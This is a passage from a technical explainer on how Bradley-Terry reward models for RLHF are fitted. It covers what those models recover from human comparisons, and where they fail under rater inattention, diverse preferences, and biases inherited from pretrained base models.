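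Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards unless developers know how noisy the raters are. If the errors were twice as large, the probability of preferring A would be σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / 2 ). Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 would then give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with errors of the original size.

The usual fit resolves this by fixing the noise at a standard size, so the reward and the KL coefficient β are both measured in units of rater noise. Training on rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 gives the same policy as training on 4, 2 and 0 with β = 2, so developers can make up for an unknown scale by tuning β.

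### Why noise reveals the strength of a preference

Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often raters choose the lower-reward response shows how far apart two responses are in reward. Raters who never made errors would therefore provide less information about the reward. If everyone always chose A over B and B over C, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C would fit perfectly, and so would 2, 1.9 and 0. With Bradley-Terry noise, A beats B 73% of the time under the first set of rewards. Under the second, A beats B only 52% of the time, and B beats C 87% of the time.

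Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Error-free comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and in some environments they are consistent with nearly any change to the reward that preserves the order. Comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise at a known level determine much more, and when an episode is a single response, they determine the reward up to an additive constant.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which the missing information changes the right decision. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should refuse it. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are identical in both cases, since people prefer a win to the safe outcome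 and the safe outcome to a loss.

Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise. The same choice frequencies give different reward gaps under Bradley-Terry and Thurstone because the two models use different noise curves. Suppose one pair splits 73 to 27 and another 99.3 to 0.7. The reward gap in the second pair is about five times the gap in the first under Bradley-Terry, but about four times under Thurstone.

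### When raters see each response once

So far, every response has been compared with the others many times. That is realistic for ranking chatbots, where the only task is to estimate one number per model. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 language models based on more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 per model on average.

For N items compared at random, reliable estimates need on the order of N log N comparisons. Sun and colleagues report that the best known methods need somewhat more than this minimum, but Fang and colleagues describe proofs that maximum likelihood achieves it up to a constant factor. For 130 models, N log N is about 630, so there are more than enough votes.

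In a typical preference dataset, N responses appear in only N/2 comparisons. With 80,000 responses, that is 40,000 comparisons, while N log N is about 900,000. More labels of the same kind would not close the gap, because each new pair brings two new responses. The comparisons also never link one prompt to another. Even perfect scores for the 80,000 responses would help little in training a policy, because the policy writes responses that nobody has compared.

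Reward models avoid this problem by predicting the score from features of the prompt and response instead of estimating a separate number for each response. Sports analysts similarly predict a new team's strength from its players or budget. In the simplest version, which dates from 1973, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the fit reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function. Thousands of comparisons on different prompts can then all help estimate how much, for example, a factual error lowers the reward.

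The strength of a preference also has to be inferred from such patterns. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that a single choice shows which response the rater preferred but not by how much. If raters chose the more accurate answer in 95% of pairs that differed in accuracy, and the more polite one in 60% of pairs that differed in politeness, a model with suitable features could learn that accuracy matters more. Kaufmann and colleagues propose adding a direct sign of strength, such as how quickly each rater decided. On simulated data, their method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Real response times are noisier, and they also depend on the rater and the length of the text.

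### Scores with no finite optimum

A single comparison has no finite maximum-likelihood solution, because the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows. The loss is 0.313 at a lead of 1 point, 0.0067 at 5 points and 0.000045 at 10. Gradient descent increases the lead d slowly because the weight 1 − σ(d) shrinks roughly as exp(−d). The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 points.

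Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite solution exists exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. The worked example meets this condition because even C won 39 comparisons. If C had lost all 200, its fitted reward would have fallen without limit.

Repeated comparisons make the condition easy to meet. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) reports simulations with ten items in which it held 98.8% of the time when each pair was compared four times. The condition always fails when each response appears in only one comparison, because every winner is unbeaten.

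The scores can still diverge when a network shares features across responses. If some setting of the network ranks every training pair as the raters did, doubling all its scores doubles the preferred response's lead in each pair and lowers every loss, so no finite set of scores is optimal. Large networks can often fit their training labels this well. In practice, developers keep the scores finite by stopping training early or penalizing large values, so the scale of the reward depends on those choices as well as on the raters. The same divergence can occur when developers fit a policy directly to comparisons.

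### Whether more data lead to the true reward

Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss converges to the true reward up to an additive constant. They assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and add four main conditions:

- A fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a smooth function of those numbers.
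- Few of the pairs have true preference probabilities close to 0 or 1.
- The network's depth, width and number of non-zero weights grow with the data at suitable rates, while each weight stays between −1 and 1.
- Training comes close to the lowest loss that such a network can reach.

The theorem bounds the average divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, with a cap that stops extreme cases from making it infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth, the bound shrinks as

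n^( −(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d) )

where n is the number of comparisons, s measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when lopsided pairs are rarer.

The result shows that the method is sound in principle, but it doesn't explain why reward models work with only tens of thousands of labels. Language model embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. With d = 2,000, s = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is about −0.002, so halving the bound would take around 10^150 times as much data. The bound covers every reward function of the given smoothness, including very intricate ones. Real reward models presumably succeed because people's preferences depend on relatively few of the features a pretrained network already represents. The theorem also treats the embedding as fixed, whereas developers often train the whole network.

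An error in a predicted probability p becomes an error in the reward difference roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. That factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 101 for a lopsided pair with p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

Luo and colleagues measure how much true reward is lost by always choosing the response with the highest fitted score. They find that clear preferences make learning easier by this measure, which appears to contradict the previous result. In general, their bound on the loss is proportional to the cube root of the mean squared error in the rewards. When the best response is clearly better on most prompts, the bound approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.001, this lowers the bound from 0.1 towards 0.001, ignoring constants. The two results are compatible because lopsided pairs make it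 easy to tell which response is better, even though they give poor estimates of how large the gap is.

### A comparison with plain classifiers

The Bradley-Terry loss may be unnecessary if the reward only has to identify the better response. Sun and colleagues tested a simpler method that ignores the pairing. It labels every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

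In the worked example, a classifier that learned how often each response won would give A, B and C log-odds of about 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps are 1.42 instead of the true 1.

The researchers ran more than 12,000 experiments with responses from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Gold reward models supplied the labels, and 5% to 38% of the labels contained simulated errors. To test each fitted reward model, they generated 500 responses per prompt, kept the one the model scored highest and checked its gold reward.

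The classifiers did better overall and, in tests at one fixed noise level, at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their advantage came from handling wrong labels better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the results, particularly when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons would help determine the separate constants for each prompt. A gold model can compare a poem with a tax calculation by subtracting two scores, but the experiments did not test whether people can make such judgements reliably.

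### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues justify the classifiers by arguing that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They say that any transformation of the rewards that preserves this ranking may change the predicted probabilities but "won't affect optimization results".

This is correct for best-of-n sampling, the method used in their experiments, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. In the three-response example, the best of three samples from the reference policy is A with probability 0.704, B with 0.259 and C with 0.037. These probabilities are the same whether A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0; 4, 2 and 0; or 2, 1.9 and 0.

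It is not correct for the KL-regularised objective of RLHF, because the closed-form policy depends on the exponentials of the scores.

| Scores for A, B and C | A, best of 3 | A, KL objective, β = 1 | B, KL objective, β = 1 | C, KL objective, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.704 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.704 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2.84, 1.42, 0 (classifier) | 0.704 | 0.769 | 0.186 | 0.045 |
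| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.704 | 0.490 | 0.443 | 0.066 |

Doubling the rewards raises A's probability from 0.665 to 0.867, exactly as halving β would. Developers can correct for this, and for the classifier's stretched scale, by raising β. But if the scores are 2, 1.9 and 0, no value of β restores the original policy, because the relative sizes of the gaps have changed.

The 12,000 runs therefore support using plain classifiers for best-of-n sampling, but don't show how well the classifiers would work as a reward for PPO. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because training a separate policy for every experiment would have taken too much compute.

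Changing the spacing of the scores can also help. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) applies an order-preserving transformation to Bradley-Terry rewards before policy training. With the untransformed rewards, performance decayed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and the transformation reduced this decay. When the researchers added a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward, the transformation also favoured responses that did well on both over ones that did very well on only one.

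## What the fit recovers when people do not choose as the model assumes

The Bradley-Terry assumption fails when raters notice some differences more easily than others or when they want different things. The fit still gives every response a score, but the scores can rank a worse response above a better one, no matter how much data developers collect.

### Limited attention

Xing, for whom the true reward is a person's fully informed judgement, models raters who miss some of the information. For each pair of responses,

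log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × ( r\*(A) − r\*(B) )

The attention multiplier measures how strongly the true difference affects the choice. It is zero or positive and can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences unrelated to merit, such as the order of the responses on the screen. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the default is always 0 and attention is always 1.

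The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. Attention falls as that effort rises.

Raters may split evenly between two responses because the responses are close in value, or because the difference is hard to see, as when one of two programs has a bug that few raters find. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the two responses nearly equal scores in both cases, although in the second case one response may be far better.

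If raters are equally attentive to every pair, their level of attention changes only the scale of the scores, which tuning β can correct. Some default habits do more harm and can't be detected from the comparison data. For example, if raters add two points to any response in a familiar format, Bradley-Terry scores fit their choices perfectly but rank a response in that format above one in another format that is truly better by one point.

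### A test for whether any scores fit

When each response has a fixed score, the score differences around any loop cancel: (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A) = 0. The log-odds of the choices must therefore sum to zero around every loop. Xing also proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses, some set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly.

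*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a simple case that fails the test. People choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of two thirds. Each choice has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 3 log 2, about 2.08. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts a 50% split for every pair.

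A loop can also fail the test when the majorities form a consistent order. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and attention is uneven. Here ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Observed log-odds | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −⅔ε |
| A over C | 2 | ½ε | ε | 2⅔ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3⅓ε |

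Raters attend ten times as closely to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. This could happen if B and C had the same layout, so that C's mistake stood out. The majority still picks the better one in each pair, since A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. But the loop sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε.

For small log-odds, the Bradley-Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit. With C's score fixed at 0, it chooses scores a and b for A and B to minimise

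(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. The fit spreads the loop's surplus of 5ε evenly, changing each pair's difference by 5ε/3. This puts B above A, although A is truly the best and wins both of its comparisons.

The reversal also occurs when ε is not tiny. At ε = 0.4, A beats B and C each about 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. Solving the full Bradley-Terry equations gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. A policy trained on these scores from an even starting point would favour B at any value of β.

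### Why more labels do not help

The example uses exact choice probabilities, so it has no sampling error that more labels could remove. If the three pairs were sampled in different proportions, the scores would change, because the fit gives more weight to the pairs that raters see more often.

A more flexible model of the rater, with terms for attention and defaults, doesn't solve the problem either. Log-odds of 1 could come from a true difference of 1 with attention of 1, a difference of 10 with attention of 0.1, or no difference and a default of 1. Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of true rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities. Developers need outside information about attention or defaults to choose between the explanations.

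Even when developers know the attention level and there are no defaults, they need many more labels if attention is low. Suppose the true difference is either +1 or −1, and developers want to find out which with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, they need at least four labels if attention is 1, at least 324 if it is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if it is 0.01. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough.

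Response time can supply some information about the size of a difference that choice labels lack. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, with the true difference known for each pair. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, since people took an average of 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the largest differences. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between participants. Judging angles is much simpler than judging chatbot responses, so these figures may not apply to preference data.

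### Cycles in real votes

Xing applied the loop test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The items in this test are the models, not individual responses. Xing started with 57,477 votes and dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

Every set of scores left at least 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance would leave some variation unexplained even if Bradley-Terry were true, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the best-fitting scores. The unexplained share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

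The excess was largest for coding prompts, where evaluation is arguably hardest, and absent for math prompts, but the data for each subject were too sparse to confirm the pattern. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06. The votes also come from many people and cover many prompts, and combining them can create cycles even if every voter pays full attention. So the test is evidence against a single score per model, but not specifically evidence of inattention.

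The misfit is also small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per vote, where a vote can carry at most 1 bit.

### People who want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or interpretation of the instructions. The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

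Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. If each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, the response with the grant wins 26.9% of the majority's votes and nearly all of the minority's, or 41.5% overall. The fitted reward for mentioning the grant is therefore about −0.34, and training makes the chatbot mention it less often.

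If the grant were worth 1,000 points to the minority, the fitted reward would hardly change, because the minority already votes for the grant almost every time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the effect more generally. When utilities are weighted sums of features with normally distributed differences, the fitted reward points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices, so users who choose almost at random get the most weight and confident users get the least.

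### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the fit behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's Borda count as its average probability of beating the other responses. They prove that the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each response any score.

The earlier worked fit shows why, since it stopped when every response's predicted wins matched its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have more actual wins too. This also explains the reversal in Xing's example. At ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 64% because it beats C by a large margin.

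*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red gets 7 wins in total, blue 6 and green 2. The Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. If nobody had compared anything with green, blue would have scored higher than red.

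Voters can exploit this. If the three who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, the totals would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters may have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

Whether red is the wrong answer depends on what developers want. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count favours such consensus candidates, but that reward models inherit its failure to respect majorities.

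Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit can rank a pair of responses in the opposite order to their average utilities, even when a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. The fit's ranking does match average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant than about other topics.

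### Limits that apply to every method

Comparisons from a mixed population do not always contain enough information to identify the response with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds even with unlimited data and users who always choose what they prefer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility when users choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

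They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and multiply the differences by a sharpness s to get the log-odds. A method's distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

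At s = 5, this is about 2.5. The proof uses a small minority with a utility of 1 for one response and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. The group sizes make every pair split exactly 50-50, so no method can tell which response the minority loves, even though that response has the highest average utility.

Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this bound, or about 6.4 at s = 5. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues show this with an example of three responses. One is popular and appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the reference policy hardly ever produces it. The other two usually lose to it. A tiny minority loves one of these two, and the majority mildly likes the other. The minority's consistent votes give its favourite slightly more wins against the popular response than the other gets, and therefore a higher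 score. The KL limit prevents the policy from producing the popular response often, so it chooses the minority's favourite, which has by far the lowest average utility.

That result depends on a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the reference policy generates. The researchers do not determine how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

### When the reward model is too simple

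The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score, but a real reward model computes scores from shared features. As a result, response B can get a higher reward than response A even when every voter prefers A, which cannot happen under the Borda count. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) studies this failure where the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. There, a response could score higher than another despite being less helpful and more harmful.

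Earlier work had shown this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can also happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Where principles disagree, a large score difference in either direction produces a high loss, so disagreement limits how large the scores can be. Within that limit, the lowest total loss may come from fitting common comparisons, or comparisons between very different responses, while fitting a small difference on which everyone agrees poorly.

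When the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons that cover all directions in feature space evenly restore unanimity under suitable assumptions. Developers might approximate this coverage by choosing or reweighting their data, though the proof concerns an idealised setting. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting method instead, and reports fewer violations of unanimity and majority preference than with the standard fit, including on data with cycles.

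Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss into one part that comes from treating different responses as identical and another that comes from inconsistent preferences among the responses it can distinguish. In tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, more detailed features reduced the first part and increased the second, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. But with nested features and a perfect fit, adding detail should never raise the total, because a richer reward model can always reproduce a simpler one's scores. The intermediate optimum probably reflects how the researchers fitted the scores.

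### Models of preference without a score

A general preference model predicts the probability that one response beats another without assigning a reward to either. The most direct version takes both responses as input. It can represent any pattern of preferences, but comparing K responses takes on the order of K² evaluations, and the prediction can depend on which response comes first.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each response a list of numbers, its embedding. In the simplest case there are two numbers, and the log-odds that response i beats response j are

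u_i · v_j − v_i · u_j

where (u, v) is the response's embedding. Swapping the responses flips the sign. If u is always 1, the log-odds become v_j − v_i, which is Bradley-Terry with −v as the reward. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89 reproduce the two-thirds cycle exactly. Larger embeddings can represent any pattern among a finite set of responses, and the model reads each response only once.

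On a dataset of cyclic preferences, this model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. It also did better than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench.

However, the policy no longer has a reward to maximise, so developers must give it a different goal. One option is to maximise its chance of beating a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. Each response then has a single score again, its average probability of beating the opponent's responses. This score is a Borda count weighted by how often the opponent produces each response.

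The other option, Nash learning, is a game between two policies. Each is trained to write responses that people prefer to the other's, and the solution is a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. In the two-thirds cycle, that policy gives A, B and C equally often. In the colour example it always gives blue, and in Xing's example it always gives A, because each of these responses beats every alternative by a majority.

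Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible worst-case distortion, with or without a KL limit. But Nash learning does not detect when a minority has strong preferences. With no KL limit, the chatbot in the Pell Grant example would never mention the grant, since most users prefer that it didn't. Training is also more complicated because the opponent changes along with the policy. And winning half the time against every rival does not measure how good the responses are.

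### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a reward but predict a distribution for each response instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

This is Thurstone's model with a separate error size, s, for each response. A large s indicates that raters disagree about the response or judge it by different standards.

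They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's training data did not include which criterion each rater had used. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to make chatbots produce harmful behaviour.

| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
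|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same model, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from scoring each response by the low end of its distribution, which penalises responses that raters disagree about. When responses were scored by the mean instead, the new model did worse than the standard one. Developers must therefore choose how cautious to be, because the data don't determine it. Scoring by a low percentile lets strong objections nearly rule out a response, which is useful against harmful answers but could also suppress a response that most people want and a few dislike.

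### Robust ways to fit a single score

Some researchers keep the single score and change how they fit it. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues minimises the number of choices that are predicted wrongly from the scores, regardless of how confident each prediction is. If users' utilities vary symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so this method ranks the responses correctly, while the standard fit can still be biased.

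In a test on simulated people modelled on real users, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true preference directions from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error. The researchers did not impose symmetry in this test. But the method follows the majority on each pair, so it would also rank the response without the Pell Grant higher. The estimator's error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard fit. For rewards that are not weighted sums of features, the guarantee covers only the order of the responses, while the KL objective also depends on the gaps between their rewards.

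*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more flexible preference model to reduce the random error in a simpler reward model. The flexible model predicts labels for extra responses from the reference policy, and a correction term keeps those predictions from biasing the fit. In the paper's tests, evaluators preferred the new policy's responses over those of the baselines 77% to 81% of the time.

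The method is "robust" only in a narrow sense. The paper's theorem splits the policy's shortfall into a part due to random error, which the method reduces, and a part due to the wrong model of preferences, which it leaves unchanged. In Xing's example, the method would still converge on scores that put B above A, but it would need fewer labels to do so.

### The case for keeping one score

A single score takes little compute, and developers can use it for best-of-n sampling, PPO or ranking thousands of responses. The alternatives are more demanding, so they are worth using only if a single score leaves out something important, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

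Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that majority cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result is about preferences in general, and real ones may be much more orderly. In the Chatbot Arena votes, scores accounted for about 96% of the variation in the log-odds, and chance explained part of the rest. But this test compared whole models, and cycles may be more common among responses to contested prompts.

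Dong and colleagues also cite a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, for data with only one label per pair. A response's score then depends on how many others it beat, so a response that beat all the others ranks first. This rules out the colour paradox within the labels, but one person's label may not match the majority's view.

The argument for a single score is strongest when inattention causes the cycles. If each response has a true reward, a model that reproduces raters' choices more faithfully also reproduces their oversights. Xing notes that Nash learning can represent cyclic choices, but that this doesn't establish what people would prefer on reflection. Nash learning happens to pick the right response in the three-response example because every majority there is right. But if most raters miss a bug and choose the faulty program, a general preference model will learn that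 the faulty program wins.

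## Inductive bias from the pretrained network and the form of the reward model

Even where one score per response is a reasonable goal, preference data rarely determine those scores. When raters see each response only once, many reward functions fit their choices equally well but score new responses differently. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these functions rather than another. In a reward model, this bias comes mostly from the pretrained language model inside it and from the way developers turn that model's output into a number.

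### The linear head

Most developers still build reward models as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, by replacing a language model's output layer, which scores every possible next token. At each token, the network produces a list of D numbers called the hidden state. The replacement layer is a linear head, a list u of D weights, and the reward is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token, the only position where the hidden state can depend on the whole response. If D is 4,000, the head adds 4,000 parameters to a network that may have billions. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, but it starts from its pretrained weights.

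The influence of pretraining is easiest to see when training changes only the head. Each comparison then moves u by a multiple of the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses. If u starts at zero, 2,000 comparisons can move it in at most 2,000 independent directions. With D = 4,000, the hidden states of responses can differ along at least 2,000 other independent directions without changing their scores.

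Many heads may still rank all the training pairs correctly. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use a 2018 theorem by Daniel Soudry and colleagues to show that gradient descent moves the head's direction towards that of the smallest u for which every preferred response scores at least one point higher than the rejected one. This u depends on the hidden states, so the same comparisons can produce different rewards on different networks.

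Suppose two networks each describe a response with two numbers, one for accuracy and one for politeness, but the second network's accuracy number is twice as large. In the only training pair, the preferred response is one unit more accurate and one unit more polite.

| | Difference in hidden states | Smallest head u | Resulting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 × accuracy + 0.5 × politeness |
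| Second network | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 × accuracy + 0.2 × politeness |

Both reward models score the preferred response exactly one point higher. Suppose that in a new pair, one response is one unit more accurate and the other is two units more polite. The first model scores the polite response 0.5 points higher, and the second scores the accurate one 0.4 points higher. The raters never made this trade-off, so the result depends on the networks' internal scales.

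### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether real reward models differ in this way. They studied ten leading open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers had suggested a difference between reward models built on Gemma and those built on Llama. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while a Llama-based one, which the same developer had trained on the same preference data, favoured variants of "Freedom".

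For the new study, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They took the answers from dictionaries of words that psychologists had compiled to measure values in text. One dictionary covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability". It also covers communion, the forming of relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". The researchers compared the words' ranks rather than their raw scores because reward models use different scales.

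For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, so it is unlikely that each family favours certain words whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

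The results for a second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about the worst thing, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to rank those words higher regardless of the question.

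The researchers then looked for the agency and communion difference in the language models that the reward models were built on. Llama 3.2 3B gave agency words relatively higher probabilities than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma favoured communion words. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also searched the whole shared vocabulary for the largest differences. If p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's, the log-ratio log(q/p) can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the average of p and q. By this measure, Llama most favoured "Freedom", and Gemma, apart from a formatting symbol, most favoured "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

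### Reward models trained on identical data

The ten public reward models differed in their data and training methods as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry loss for both. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from the Unified Feedback dataset.

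With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The gap in final scores depended little on the choice of dataset but shrank with more data. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

The reward model built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma's, and training on the Skywork data did not reduce the preference. After more than 100,000 comparisons, it still differed from both of the others. The 100,000 figure is therefore specific to one pair of base models and one contrast in values.

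Christian and colleagues found a large gap even in two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The developers of those models had kept the language model's output layer and added a penalty that preserves its ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues raise the possibility that preserving this ability may also preserve the language model's old values. They call for targeted experiments, since nobody had trained the same models without the penalty.

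One-word answers to broad questions are unlike the conversations in most preference datasets, so they show how a reward model behaves where the data offer little guidance. The gap may be smaller for ordinary chatbot responses. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them. This may have helped preserve the pretrained model's values, because training every weight could change the model more.

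These experiments measure reward models, not the policies that developers train with them. For policies, Christian and colleagues cite concurrent work by Sonia Murthy and colleagues, who also found that differences between base models narrowed during RLHF without disappearing. A policy can inherit values from its own reference model through the KL penalty and from the reward model's base. Without the penalty, it could still inherit values from the reward model's base.

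### Implicit rewards

Developers can also compute a reward without a linear head. Solving the closed-form policy from earlier for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

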